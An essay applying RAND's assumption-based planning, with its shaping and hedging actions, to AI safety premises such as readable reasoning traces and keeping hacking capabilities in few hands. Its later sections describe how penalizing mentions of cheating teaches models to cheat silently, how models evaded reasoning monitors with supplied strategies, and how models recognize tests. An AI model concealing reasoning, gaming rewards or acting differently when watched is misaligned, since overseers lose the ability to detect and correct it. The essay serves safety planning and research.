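# Hedging versus Shaping Actions in AI Safety Strategy

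## What shaping and hedging actions are

Shaping actions and hedging actions are two ways of protecting a plan against the failure of an assumption it depends on. A shaping action is meant to keep the assumption true, while a hedging action prepares for it to turn out false. Both terms were already common among strategic planners when RAND, a US nonprofit research institution, defined them precisely in its work for the US Army. They are useful in AI safety because plans there also rest on assumptions about the future that may fail, such as the assumption that advanced AI models will keep reasoning in text that people can read.

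*Assumption-Based Planning* (2002), by James Dewar, one of the developers of RAND's method, gives the example of someone who has planned a romantic dinner at a restaurant on Friday night but whose car has been acting up. Taking the car to the shop is a shaping action. It lowers the chance of a breakdown but doesn't help if the car breaks down anyway. Asking a neighbor today whether their car would be free that night is a hedging action, and so is joining an auto club that would send help. These make a breakdown matter less without changing how likely it is.

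### RAND's method and its definitions

In 1987 RAND began helping the Army's Training and Doctrine Command with Army 21, a planning exercise in which the Army extrapolated trends 30 years ahead. Ben-Horin and Schwarz (1988), in *Army 21 as the U.S. Army's Future Warfighting Concept*, a critical review for RAND, called projections over 30 to 40 years highly speculative. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, in *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, recall that the approach seemed dubious even then. RAND's researchers instead took the Army's existing plan and asked what would have to be true of the world for it to work. This idea gained a wider audience when the end of the Cold War made even short-range military planning uncertain.

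*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) sets out the method in five steps. Planners first list the assumptions on which the plan depends, then identify those that a plausible event could overturn before the planning horizon, the furthest date the plan has to cover. For each of these vulnerable assumptions, they define signposts that would show it weakening, shaping actions that would influence whether it holds, and hedging actions that would prepare the organization in case the assumption fails. The last three steps need only the results of the first two, so planners can do them in any order or at the same time. Planners then add the resulting actions and signposts to their existing plan.

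The definitions, with "premise" for RAND's word "assumption", run as follows:

- A premise is an assertion about some characteristic of the future that underlies what an organization does or plans to do. Whether the assertion is true plays no part in the definition.
- A load-bearing premise is one whose failure would force significant changes in the plan. The word in 1993 was "important"; Dewar changed it in the later book.
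- A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly indicates a change in how vulnerable a premise is. To count as clear it has to be unambiguous and genuine, so a sign that an opponent could easily fake makes a poor signpost.
- A shaping action is something an organization does in the current planning cycle to control the vulnerability of a load-bearing premise.
- A hedging action is something an organization does in the current planning cycle to be better prepared if a load-bearing premise fails.

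"Load-bearing" is narrower than "important". The Army's plans assumed that it would fight alongside the forces of other nations, and it had spent a great deal of money and effort preparing for that. But the assumption wasn't load-bearing, because the Army would operate in the same way if it fought alone.

A hedging action must be taken in the current planning cycle. Dewar and colleagues explain this with a picnic. If it might rain, the organizers can hedge by clearing a space indoors, deciding who will carry what, and putting the barbecue under the eaves. Carrying the table inside once the rain starts isn't a hedging action, because nobody needs to do it beforehand. A hedge is therefore only the part of a backup plan that has to be done now because it can't be done later.

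### How the two differ

Dewar and colleagues describe shaping as the success-oriented part of their method and hedging as the failure-oriented part. To shape, planners need to know how the premise could fail and how much control they have over that, but, unlike in hedging, they don't need to picture what would happen afterwards. For example, picnic organizers who could stop the rain would only need to know that rain would spoil the picnic.

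To hedge, planners have to replan as if the premise had already failed, even though its failure is only plausible. They work out what the organization would do in that world, then identify which parts of that response it would have to begin today. This is the most laborious step of the method, and RAND strongly recommends writing a description of the imagined world to help with it. RAND also gives rules for when to take each kind of action, and warns that a clumsy hedge can weaken a shaping action.

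Shaping also requires planners to decide which way they want the premise to go, while a hedge makes sense whatever they prefer. For example, it makes sense to clear a space indoors in case it rains, whether or not you were looking forward to the picnic.

An organization usually wants a premise to hold, because it has already invested relying on it. But a shaping action can also aim to make a premise fail. Suppose defenders have planned for an attack along one route, then find a way to defend a second route that would go much worse for the enemy. They now want their original premise to be false, so they try to make the second route look attractive.

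Something similar happened at a workshop the Army held for Army 21. One group explored a world in which the United Nations had taken over as the world's policeman and relied on regional armies for its land operations. They redesigned the US Army around a small combat force, with much of the rest doing training and domestic assistance. They then judged this world preferable to the present one and listed actions that might bring it about. This was difficult because the Army controlled very little of what would have to change.

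### One premise, worked through

In the Army 21 work, the best example of a premise that planners wanted to keep is that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. RAND's researchers took the Army's draft doctrine of September 1990, interviewed the team that had written it, and agreed with them on a list of 23 premises, 15 explicit and eight implicit. The premise about weapons was one of the implicit ones. To argue that the doctrine rested on it, the researchers showed how much the doctrine relied on those weapons, how it would suffer without them, and that it didn't discuss what to do if they didn't work.

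To find out which premises were vulnerable, the researchers gave a puzzle to 16 RAND and Army experts, 14 of whom completed it. The experts were to imagine that they had been asleep for 30 years and had to guess what the Army's missions were and how it fought. They had to choose ten yes-or-no questions to ask about the world before guessing. The puzzle was meant to stop them from extrapolating from the news. Some of the experts asked whether there had been breakthroughs in weapons and propulsion, and whether projectile weapons still dominated the battlefield. The researchers used such questions to identify plausible ways the long-range weapons premise could fail.

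The workshop then considered a world in which the spread of new weapons technology had cancelled the American advantage. Signposts were fairly easy to define. Rivals might demonstrate or field technology that defeated precision guidance or stealth, or American weapons might plainly fail in a war. The main shaping action was to fund enough research into countermeasures against precision guidance and stealth, and into ways of defeating those countermeasures, to keep the weapons effective. Dewar and colleagues concede that this may look obvious, but they claim that the method tied the research budget to the doctrine, so that the Army could see what it stood to lose if its technical edge eroded.

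They note that the failure of such a premise can come as a surprise, as anti-tank weapons did in the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and that this is a reason to start hedging immediately. They name no particular hedge for this premise, but one in their sense would be to write and rehearse a way of fighting that doesn't depend on long-range strikes. More research on stealth might be prudent, but it wouldn't qualify as a hedge because it would be worth little if stealth stopped working.

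### Neighboring uses of the words

In finance, a hedge is a position whose gains offset losses on another position. An airline worried about fuel prices, for example, buys contracts that pay out when fuel gets more expensive. This overlaps somewhat with RAND's sense of the word, and Dewar calls insurance a classic hedging action. But a financial hedge pays money and requires someone willing to take on the risk at a price. Most hedges in RAND's sense provide readiness rather than money, as the cleared space indoors lets the picnic go ahead if it rains. Diversification also differs slightly from hedging in RAND's sense. Spreading a budget over many projects hedges against a premise failing only if some of those projects would still be worth having after it failed.

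Specialists in adaptive policymaking, who design public policies to change as conditions change, use the terms in a sense closer to RAND's, but not identical. Walker, Marchau and Kwakkel (2019), in *Dynamic Adaptive Planning (DAP)*, build partly on RAND's method. They limit hedging actions to uncertain threats to a plan, and call preparation for a certain or very likely threat a "mitigating" action. RAND counts any preparation for the failure of a premise as hedging, however likely the failure is. Walker and his coauthors also separate the signpost, which is the information planners monitor, from the "trigger", the critical level at which they act. RAND's definition of a signpost includes both. The two approaches differ less on shaping, for which Walker and his coauthors give the example of a company using marketing to change demand.

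Some work at RAND uses the terms more loosely. Davis (2012) describes a planning method that colleagues developed separately, in which one strand of strategy shapes the environment and another hedges. The hedges include reserve capabilities and vigorous research and development. They guard against shocks that nobody can practically plan for in detail, and they are not tied to a particular premise. In assumption-based planning, each action is tied to a premise, so planners know which actions to reconsider when a premise becomes more or less secure.

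### Does the method work?

Nobody has rigorously shown that Assumption-Based Planning leads to better plans. Dewar and colleagues, who developed it, wrote that nothing done in the short term can "prove" a planning method, and that following a single plan over the years won't either, unless a competing plan runs in parallel. They instead asked whether planners find the method useful, and by that measure they declared it a success. A decade later, Dewar listed users in all the main branches of the US military and at least two foreign ones, along with a large water district, a Fortune 100 company and several bodies in higher education. Davis, a RAND colleague, calls the method well honed and frequently used. Echevarria, who was outside RAND, criticized a US military concept for resting on faulty assumptions and recommended adapting the method to test such concepts. This is evidence that planners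 like the method, which is weaker than evidence that their plans turned out better.

Dewar adds that prevented surprises are hard to measure directly, and offers two stories instead. In late 2000 RAND's researchers told the head of planning at a manufacturing company that its plans appeared to assume an endless economic boom. He was taken aback, but agreed to think about a downturn. The market turned before the company had got very far, and Dewar's verdict is that it was not entirely prepared but not entirely surprised. The other story is the long-range weapons premise, which led the Army to write the importance of keeping its lead into its doctrine. The lead then became more secure. Neither story tells us much about the value of the actions, since in one the failure arrived before the company had acted, and in the other the premise held and might have held anyway. (Dewar also dates the weapons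 finding to 1987, which is hard to square with the 1993 report's use of a document from 1990.)

In the most fully documented application, the Army asked RAND to run the method's first two steps on Force XXI, the Army's concept for operations in the early twenty-first century. Dewar, Isaacson and Leed extracted 51 explicit premises and 21 implicit ones and sent them to Army planners, more than 80 percent of whom replied. The most serious weakness they found concerned operations other than war, such as peacekeeping, and they acknowledge that the Army already knew about it. The noteworthy premises with no planned action attached came as little surprise to the people who had developed the concept. The exercise did catch a claim that Asia would need the most attention, which a single commenter had got into the document and which planners across the Army rejected. Because RAND stopped after step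 two, the case does not show whether the method produces good shaping or hedging actions.

The method gave disappointing results in at least one case. Dewar and colleagues applied it to an Army list of desirable equipment programs, which was ranked but had no cost limit, and found only very general assumptions. They think this happened because planners reveal their assumptions when they give something up, and they didn't have to give up anything to make this list. The method is therefore of little use to an organization that hasn't yet chosen between its options, because it has few assumptions to examine.

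The best story of hedges working comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. As Dewar and colleagues retell it from a book by Peter Schwartz, Shell's planners imagined a collapse in oil prices when prices had been high for nearly ten years. The company avoided overinvesting in new fields and buying other oil companies at premium prices. When prices did fall, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. Shell was using its own scenario planning, so the result can't be credited to RAND's method, and it is a single success chosen after the event.

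### The AI terms

The AI models that matter here are language models, which produce text a small piece at a time and compute each piece from the text so far. Given a hard problem, a recent model usually writes out a long stretch of working, called its reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers or acts. A model can do only so much computation for each piece of text, so on a long problem it helps to write down intermediate results and go back to them, as people do in long division on paper. This makes the trace useful to an overseer, because if a model is working towards something it shouldn't, there is a decent chance that the trace will contain some of that work.

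However, the trace can leave out what drove the model's answer, or include a justification that played no part in producing it. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning, its actions and other evidence. It depends on the overseer as well as the model, since a careful reader with good tools will catch things that a hurried one misses.

Latent reasoning is reasoning that a model carries out in its internal numerical states without writing it as text. Every language model does some of this, because that is how it computes each word. The concern is that some designs and training methods would let a model do far more of it, until the written trace becomes a small part of the reasoning or disappears. Researchers can examine the numbers, but they can't read them like text.

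Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, is a large part of how models come to reason well. Developers have a model attempt many tasks, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts more likely. Often the score depends only on the result, such as whether a program passes its tests. Such a score does nothing to keep the trace in plain English, and if some private shorthand earned higher scores, training would favor the shorthand. If developers also score the trace, a model that loses points whenever its trace mentions cheating may learn to stop mentioning it while continuing to cheat. The premise that advanced models will go on reasoning in text people can read is therefore vulnerable in RAND's sense, and it is also load-bearing for any safety plan that relies on overseers reading the trace.

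## Turning a premise into a shaping action and a hedging action

The same premise can fail in several ways, and an action that protects it against one of them may do nothing about the rest. Dewar and colleagues give the example of a Cold War premise, that the US Army would keep large forces in Europe. The Soviet threat could have disappeared, an enemy could have overrun Europe, the Europeans could have asked the Army to leave, American voters could have forced a withdrawal, or the United States could have disbanded its army. Good relations with the West German government would have made an eviction less likely but wouldn't have stopped an invasion. Planners therefore need to find the routes to failure before they choose actions. The whole procedure has five steps:

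1. Word the premise so that people could see it fail.
2. List the separate routes by which it could fail.
3. Ask, for each route, who controls it.
4. Write one shaping action and one hedging action for each route.
5. Name a signpost for each route, and someone to watch it.

It would be hard to tell whether the premise "advanced models will go on reasoning in text people can read" had failed, because it leaves open which models, how readable, and until when. A better version might be "Until the end of 2028, a monitor that reads the reasoning traces of the leading developers' best models will catch nine out of ten planted attempts at sabotage." The numbers are arbitrary, but two people who disagree about AI could agree on whether this had failed. The new wording also covers traces that are in perfect English but leave out the sabotage, which the first version would miss.

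When planners list routes, they should ask what could happen rather than what they expect to happen. In the Army's case, the threat disappeared, which Dewar and colleagues admit wouldn't have looked like the most plausible route beforehand. They think outsiders may be better at this step than people inside the organization.

Who can take the shaping action depends on who controls the route. If another organization controls it, the planners' own shaping action is to persuade, pay or regulate that organization. If they can't influence anyone with control over the route, they can leave the shaping action blank and put their effort into the hedging action.

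Good signposts often come from thinking about how a route would begin. Shell was considering an expensive platform for the Troll gas field, and the plan relied on gas prices staying high. Its planners worried that better relations between the Soviet Union and NATO countries would end an informal agreement that limited Soviet suppliers to 35 percent of the European market. They therefore listed people who might lead Soviet reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev and the economist Abel Aganbegyan. In 1985 Gorbachev brought Aganbegyan to Moscow as chief economic adviser, a change Shell could notice long before any cheap gas arrived.

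### "Loss of Oversight" as a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has done something very similar for the premises behind AI oversight, though without RAND's vocabulary. In *Loss of Oversight*, which the institute published in May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues examined how people might lose the ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards. They interviewed 25 experts from leading AI developers, government, nonprofits and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They looked at five sources of evidence about a model: its behavior, its reasoning traces, its internal numerical states, its memory, and training that makes it more honest. For each, they listed the properties overseers rely on, how those properties could degrade, and what developers could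 do to preserve them.

They found more than twenty of these "degradation pathways", which correspond to routes in the procedure. For example, today's models store their memories and send each other messages in text, so people can read both. Future models might store memories as numbers instead. They might also keep changing their weights (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) while people are using them. In another pathway, which is already visible, models increasingly recognize when someone is testing them and adjust their behavior.

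Taylor, the lead author, explains that the team rated a pathway "likely" if they saw a 55 to 75 percent chance that the problem would reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development. A pathway at the top of the severity scale would substantially compromise a source of evidence and leave no clear fallback. RAND similarly ranks vulnerabilities by multiplying the importance of a premise by the chance that it fails. Unlike RAND's ranking, the AISI scale also shows where a hedge is missing.

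These ratings are judgments, and the experts disagreed about some of the largest questions. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* lists several, including whether models that reason in their internal states will replace those that reason in text, and whether monitoring a model's actions is enough to prevent harm. Relying heavily on the percentages would be unwise, but the list of pathways is useful even to someone who rejects every percentage.

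The recommendations divide neatly into preserving, tracking and preparing fallbacks:

- **Preserving (shaping).** Developers should keep the most informative and fragile kinds of evidence out of training, which covers the norm against training on reasoning traces. They should keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and keep logs good enough to reproduce worrying behavior.
- **Tracking (signposts).** Developers should specify which properties their safety claims rely on, measure those properties, and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments "do not silently expire".
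- **Preparing fallbacks (hedging).** Researchers should develop other sources of evidence, such as honesty training and tools for examining internal states, along with ways to limit the harm an untrustworthy model could do.

Taylor and colleagues also want developers to use a varied portfolio of existing techniques. The team thinks existing techniques could have prevented some past failures, so much of this is good practice that developers have neglected. A varied portfolio is also a hedge if the techniques don't all fail for the same reason. Taylor wants researchers to find out which techniques would share a cause of failure.

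RAND's procedure deals poorly with vulnerabilities that occur together. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to treat each vulnerability in isolation because M vulnerabilities can occur in 2^M − 1 combinations. The advice is understandable, since twenty vulnerabilities have more than a million combinations. They allow exceptions where a particular combination clearly needs attention, and AI oversight probably has a few. For example, a model that became better at recognizing tests and also reasoned less in text would weaken both audits and monitoring, which are each supposed to make up for gaps in the other.

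### Keeping dangerous hacking skills in a few hands

A second premise is that the most dangerous cyber capabilities will stay with a few developers. While it holds, those developers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and let defenders use a new model first. They lose most of this control if another company publishes the weights of an equally capable model, because anyone can then download that model and the release can't be undone.

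"Most dangerous" is a moving target, so the premise needs better wording. It could mean that no model with public weights hacks as well as the best restricted models. It could also mean that only a few restricted models can carry out a serious attack from start to finish. In July 2026 a single set of tests gave different answers for these two versions. The tests were of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and the results are in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

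Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The best models ran code of their own choosing in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Public-weight models were therefore still well behind. But Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four models, all restricted, had done in earlier tests. The institutes concluded that such successes were "no longer exclusive to a small set of models".

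The second version had therefore failed, at least for weak targets. The simulated network had no active defenders, no penalty for triggering alarms, and a deliberate path for the attacker. A planner should still prefer this version, with the threshold set by what real defenders can withstand, because a hacked hospital is harmed just as much if some other model is better at hacking. A reasonable wording for the next planning cycle might be "Until the end of 2027, only a few restricted models will be able to break into a well-defended corporate network on their own." The table applies the other four steps to this wording.

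| Route to failure | Who controls it | Shaping action | Hedging action | Signpost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model | That developer, and governments that control chip exports | Restrict chip exports; persuade developers to filter training data | Build the capacity to patch software within hours | Scores of public-weight models on fixed hacking tests |
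| Someone steals a restricted model's weights | The developer that holds them | Secure the weights | Agree in advance how to warn defenders and give them the same model | Traces of a break-in, or the model turning up elsewhere |
| Someone leaks the research ideas behind a restricted model | The developer and its staff | Limit who knows the ideas | Take unneeded systems off the internet | Rivals matching the model with much less computing power |
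| Resellers sell access to a restricted model | The developer and the police | Check customers and close resold accounts | Find and replace forgotten passwords and access keys | Attacks that investigators trace to resold accounts |

Export controls address the first route by making it harder for rivals to get the chips they need for training, but banned chips can still reach them. Constantin (2026) notes in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the White House accused Moonshot in July 2026 of using banned Nvidia chips. Export controls also don't prevent the theft of model weights, and good security for weights doesn't stop a company from publishing its own.

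Filtering training data is the shaping action with the clearest numbers. In October 2026, Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, before publishing its weights. The company wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released version solved 81 percent of the tasks, compared with 90.5 percent for a version trained on the unfiltered data. DeepSeek's open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7 percent, and Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent.

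The cuts achieved Moonshot's aim, because without them its model would have beaten DeepSeek's at hacking. At best, they helped the premise hold only slightly. The released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor, and an attacker who wanted more could download DeepSeek's. Such a filter keeps a capability scarce only if every developer of leading open-weight models uses one, and Moonshot controls only its own models. Anyone with the weights could also try to train the missing material back in.

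The hedging actions don't depend on Moonshot's or DeepSeek's cooperation. Earlier in 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, told all organizations to prepare for a rush of software updates as people using AI uncovered flaws that had built up over decades. This preparation is a hedge in RAND's strict sense. An organization can't apply a patch before it exists, but it can find out what software it runs and practice updating it quickly. The patches did arrive, and by November the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of an operating system used on most servers, had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

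The attacks followed, but the signpost for them appeared late. On November 3 officials still hadn't seen a rise in exploitation to match the number of new flaws, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks and dated it to September. An organization that had waited for the incident figures would have started preparing about two months late.

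The November 24 statement also contains the best evidence that this hedge works. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that attackers were combining hacking software originally written to test defenses with cheap open models or illegally resold access to restricted ones. They exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC thought standard security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. The agency has an interest in people following its advice, but the claim is plausible because the attackers were mostly finding old mistakes faster.

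The hedge may still fail against stronger models. Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). On December 1 the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, which contains no planted flaw. It advised exposing less to the internet and patching within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). AISI's network would make a good signpost for the reworded premise, because the premise would be in serious doubt if a model with public weights solved it.

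### Premises worth making false

So far the aim has been to keep a premise true. But people who write safety plans often choose pessimistic premises on purpose, so that the plan doesn't depend much on luck, and they would be delighted if some of those premises turned out to be false.

In *What's the short timeline plan?*, Hobbhahn (2025), who works at the AI safety organization Apollo Research, asked in January 2025 what a company should do if it expected to build an AI by 2027 that could replace a top AI researcher, and wasn't willing to delay by more than three months. Among other things, Hobbhahn recommends a shaping action, which is to keep models' reasoning readable even if this doubles the cost of normal uses and makes high-stakes ones up to five times as expensive. The matching hedging action, if companies lose readable reasoning anyway, is to rely mainly on control, meaning safeguards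 that would work even if the model were secretly plotting against its overseers. The signpost is a company finding that its training is producing unreadable reasoning. Hobbhahn says the company should share this as soon as possible, because other people's research priorities ought to change.

The plan rests on several pessimistic premises, including that there will be no major changes in governance. Hobbhahn allows for some mandatory audits, but no major treaties and no bigger laws in the US or UK. In the top reply, the commenter Akash accepts that this is a reasonable assumption but objects to planning around it. A plan that assumes governments won't react in time leaves out work that could make the US government more likely to get involved, or more likely to do something useful if it did.

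Akash's suggestions include both kinds of action. Demonstrating dangerous capabilities and rehearsing explanations for senior policymakers are shaping actions, meant to make the premise false. Drafting proposals for a large national or international AI project and working out how to verify that countries follow the rules are mostly hedges. They would be ready if governments suddenly became worried, whatever the cause. Akash thinks this could happen quickly and cites the Patriot Act, which followed the September 11 attacks. Hobbhahn welcomed the reply and wanted to see a plan that relied mainly on governance.

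I think Akash is right about this, with one qualification about wording.

 

Governments could also get involved and make things worse, so the premise to attack is "governments will do nothing useful" rather than "governments will do nothing".

Another commenter disputed the premise that the leading companies will keep their lead. An employee can leak an idea for a more efficient model much more easily than a thief can steal the weights, and the commenter was about 80 percent confident that such ideas would matter most. A third commenter replied that governments couldn't control AI at all in such a world, and favored working on technical safety and on making defense easier relative to attack. In RAND's terms, the third commenter believes that no shaping actions are available and only hedging actions are left.

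### Actions that are hard to classify

In most cases, an action is a shaping action if it changes the chance that the premise fails, and a hedging action if its results would still be worth having if the premise had already failed.

Measurement is usually neither a shaping action nor a hedging action. Testing Kimi K3 checked a signpost, but it didn't make hacking skills scarcer or protect anyone's network. An organization that spent its whole budget on measurement would know in detail how its premise was failing but have nothing ready, though measurement is easy to mistake for hedging because both involve looking ahead. Publishing the results can be a shaping action, however, if developers behave differently because they know that outsiders will see the scores.

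Some actions both shape and hedge. When Linux developers fix a security flaw, they make it harder to break into the servers where AI companies keep their weights, so the most dangerous models are less likely to leak. They also protect everyone else who relies on Linux if those models leak anyway. A planner should count both benefits but estimate them separately, because the first disappears once the weights have leaked.

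Whether an action is a hedge or a shaping action can also depend on which premise the planner has in mind. Faster patching is a hedge for the premise that dangerous hacking skills will stay with a few developers, but a shaping action for the premise that a well-run hospital can keep attackers out.

Dewar and colleagues seem to misclassify an example in RAND's own report. Shell's planners were testing the premise that oil prices would stay high, and they realized that a collapse would force the company to sell its gasoline for less. Shell therefore began research on a cleaner, high-performance gasoline that it could sell at a higher price. Dewar and colleagues call this a shaping action "to keep gas prices high". But a better gasoline would not have noticeably affected the world price of oil. The research was meant to leave Shell better off if that price collapsed, which makes it a hedging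 action for the premise Shell was testing. It counts as shaping only if the premise is that Shell's own gasoline will sell at a high price.

Shell's oil-trading system is a clearer example of a hedging action. Shell's planners had imagined a world in which investors traded oil like any other commodity. The company started designing a trading system for that world early, because such systems generally take years to build. The system did nothing to hold oil prices up, but it was running by the time they collapsed.

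## Designing shaping actions: keeping AI reasoning readable

To keep a premise true, planners first need to know why it is true now. Reasoning traces have been informative partly because of how developers train language models, and partly because of how transformers, the design behind nearly all leading models, do long calculations. Developers could change either the training or the design.

### Why traces have been informative

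A transformer computes each token (a short piece of text) by passing numbers up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. A result from the top layer can get back to the bottom only if the model writes something and then reads it. In a model with L layers, a chain of steps that each depend on the last can therefore be only about L steps long unless it passes through text. If the model writes T tokens along the way, the limit rises to about L × T. With 100 layers and 10,000 tokens, that is a million steps instead of 100.

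*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) concludes that a transformer has to use its reasoning trace as working memory on sufficiently hard tasks. An overseer can usually read the trace because models first learn to predict an enormous amount of human writing, and afterwards they tend to use words as people do. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, but writing in plain English is a learned habit that further training could change.

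Models also write down a lot of reasoning that they don't need to write down. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. A model that merely tends to write down its plans could stop doing so and still carry out a theft, whereas a model that needs its trace to plan the theft would fail without it.

Traces are often candid because developers usually score only the final answer. OpenAI compares the trace to a person's private thoughts, which nobody punishes. When a user asks an ordinary chatbot to think out loud, its reasoning is less trustworthy because the developer has trained all of the chatbot's text to look helpful and harmless.

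Models that cheat or sabotage a task have often written things like "Let's hack" in their traces. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan and colleagues, found that monitors that read traces outperform monitors that see only actions, and that longer traces are typically easier to monitor. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes a harder test by Emmons and colleagues, who gave models increasing help in hiding reasoning they needed for the task, including an explanation of the monitor, specific strategies for evading it and an unmonitored space to plan in. Prompts with specific plans had some success, and an automated search for strategies did better. With enough training against the monitor, models evaded it completely. Models therefore find it hard to hide reasoning they need, unless their training has rewarded hiding it.

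Schulz uses the distinction to set out a two-part safety case, a structured argument that a system won't cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't do the dangerous task without its trace, and then that a monitor would catch the dangerous reasoning in the trace. The trace can be an incomplete account of the model's thinking, as long as the model needs it for the dangerous task. But Korbak and colleagues admit that some serious harms may not need much reasoning, particularly once people routinely trust models with high-stakes work.

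### Four routes to failure

In July 2025, about 40 researchers, many of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, described four ways reasoning traces could stop being informative (Korbak et al.).

One route to unreadable reasoning is more reinforcement learning, which may carry a model further from the human writing it started with. The evidence for this is mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) reports that training on answers a computer can check sometimes makes traces more monitorable, apparently because the model settles on a narrower range of reasoning patterns. But the gains were negligible on excessively hard tasks, and allowing longer contexts in training could reduce them. Leading developers want their models to do long, hard tasks, so they probably shouldn't count on these gains.

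Developers can also train on the reasoning trace directly, for example by rewarding it for being short, using valid steps, following a certain style or containing nothing offensive. These are reasonable goals, but each gives the model an incentive to write something other than what helps it reach the answer.

A third route is indirect pressure, where training changes the trace even though no score depends on it. The same weights produce the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good can make the trace look good too. Human raters who can see the trace may mark an answer down because of it. Developers may also use a monitor to find tasks on which models cheat, fix those tasks and train again. Over many rounds, the cheating that remains would tend to be the kind the monitor misses.

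The remaining route is a new architecture. A looped transformer, for example, passes its internal states through the same layers several times. With k loops, the limit on unwritten reasoning rises from about L steps to about k × L, so the model needs a written trace for fewer tasks. Other designs pass internal states from one step to the next without turning them into words, and might not need a written trace at all.

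### How a penalty teaches concealment

Direct training on traces is the route with the clearest mechanism. Suppose a model earns 1 point if its program passes a set of tests, and loses half a point if a monitor finds talk of cheating in its trace. The task is hard, so an honest attempt passes one time in five and earns 0.2 points on average. An attempt that cheats earns 0.5 points if the trace mentions the cheating and 1 point if it doesn't.

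1. The model makes many attempts. Most of those that cheat mention it, but a few happen not to.
2. Those few get the highest scores.
3. Training makes everything about them more likely, which includes both the cheating and the silence.
4. The next batch contains more silent cheating, and the process repeats until the monitor finds almost nothing.

The developer wanted to penalize cheating but could penalize only the mention of it. If honest attempts nearly always passed, the model might learn to be honest before it ever tried cheating silently, but silent cheating would still earn the most reward. Silent cheating also requires a cheat simple enough to carry out without writing down the plan. Many cheats are that simple, such as writing a program that just returns the answers the tests expect.

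In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained models against a monitor that read their reasoning traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the result as showing that such training can leave the bad behavior in place while making it harder to see. Other experiments had found that traces stayed readable under similar pressure, so for a while it was unclear when developers should worry.

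Researchers made progress on this in 2026 by separating the part of the score that depends on the answer from the part that depends on the trace. The two parts conflict if a trace can't score well while truthfully describing the work that earns a good answer score, as with the cheating model. A reward for writing the trace in capital letters doesn't conflict with the answer score, because a model can describe a cheat in capitals. A reward for sound reasoning steps may even help, since sound steps also lead to better answers.

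The researchers then trained models on two tasks, inserting a hidden flaw into code and tracking a series of coin flips. Monitorability fell sharply under conflicting rewards and stayed high under the others. In the coin task, for instance, a penalty on length led the model to use abbreviations too ambiguous to follow. Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on, which may explain why some earlier experiments hadn't produced concealment.

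This gives developers something to check before they start training, although two small tasks provide little evidence about training a leading model. The check also requires knowing what behavior the answer score favors. A developer who knew that the tests rewarded cheating would fix them, so the dangerous conflicts are likely to be ones nobody has noticed.

Hiding the trace from the scorer doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that models still concealed their reasoning when the monitor saw only their outputs, and identifies two causes. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may generalize to writing safe-looking traces. Second, because the answer depends on the trace, a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, so training reinforces both.

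### Which action blocks which route

Most developers' first shaping action is a rule against training on traces, which blocks the direct route. The rule requires developers to keep traces away from every program that scores attempts. Keeping them away from human raters as well would block part of the indirect route. *Output Supervision* adds two changes to training, one for each cause of spillover. Together, these changes improved monitorability and task performance compared with regular training.

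Models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning, and nobody has proposed a norm against doing more of it. Korbak and colleagues come closest. They suggest that developers measure monitorability during training and, if it falls, go back to an earlier saved version of the model. The developer would then lose whatever the model had learned since that version.

Avoiding opaque architectures blocks the fourth route. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI companies, recommends in its *Issue Brief* (2026) that developers prefer designs that need a written trace for long reasoning, until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states as they now learn from its trace. Schulz notes that developers might avoid opaque designs voluntarily or because governments require it. Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that more capable AI mustn't come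 at the expense of our ability to scrutinize it.

Evaluations and disclosure don't block any route by themselves, but published scores can push developers to protect monitorability. For this to work, companies need to measure the same things. OpenAI made that easier in April 2026 by releasing most of the datasets in its evaluation suite and the code for its main metric (Guan, Wang et al., 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*).

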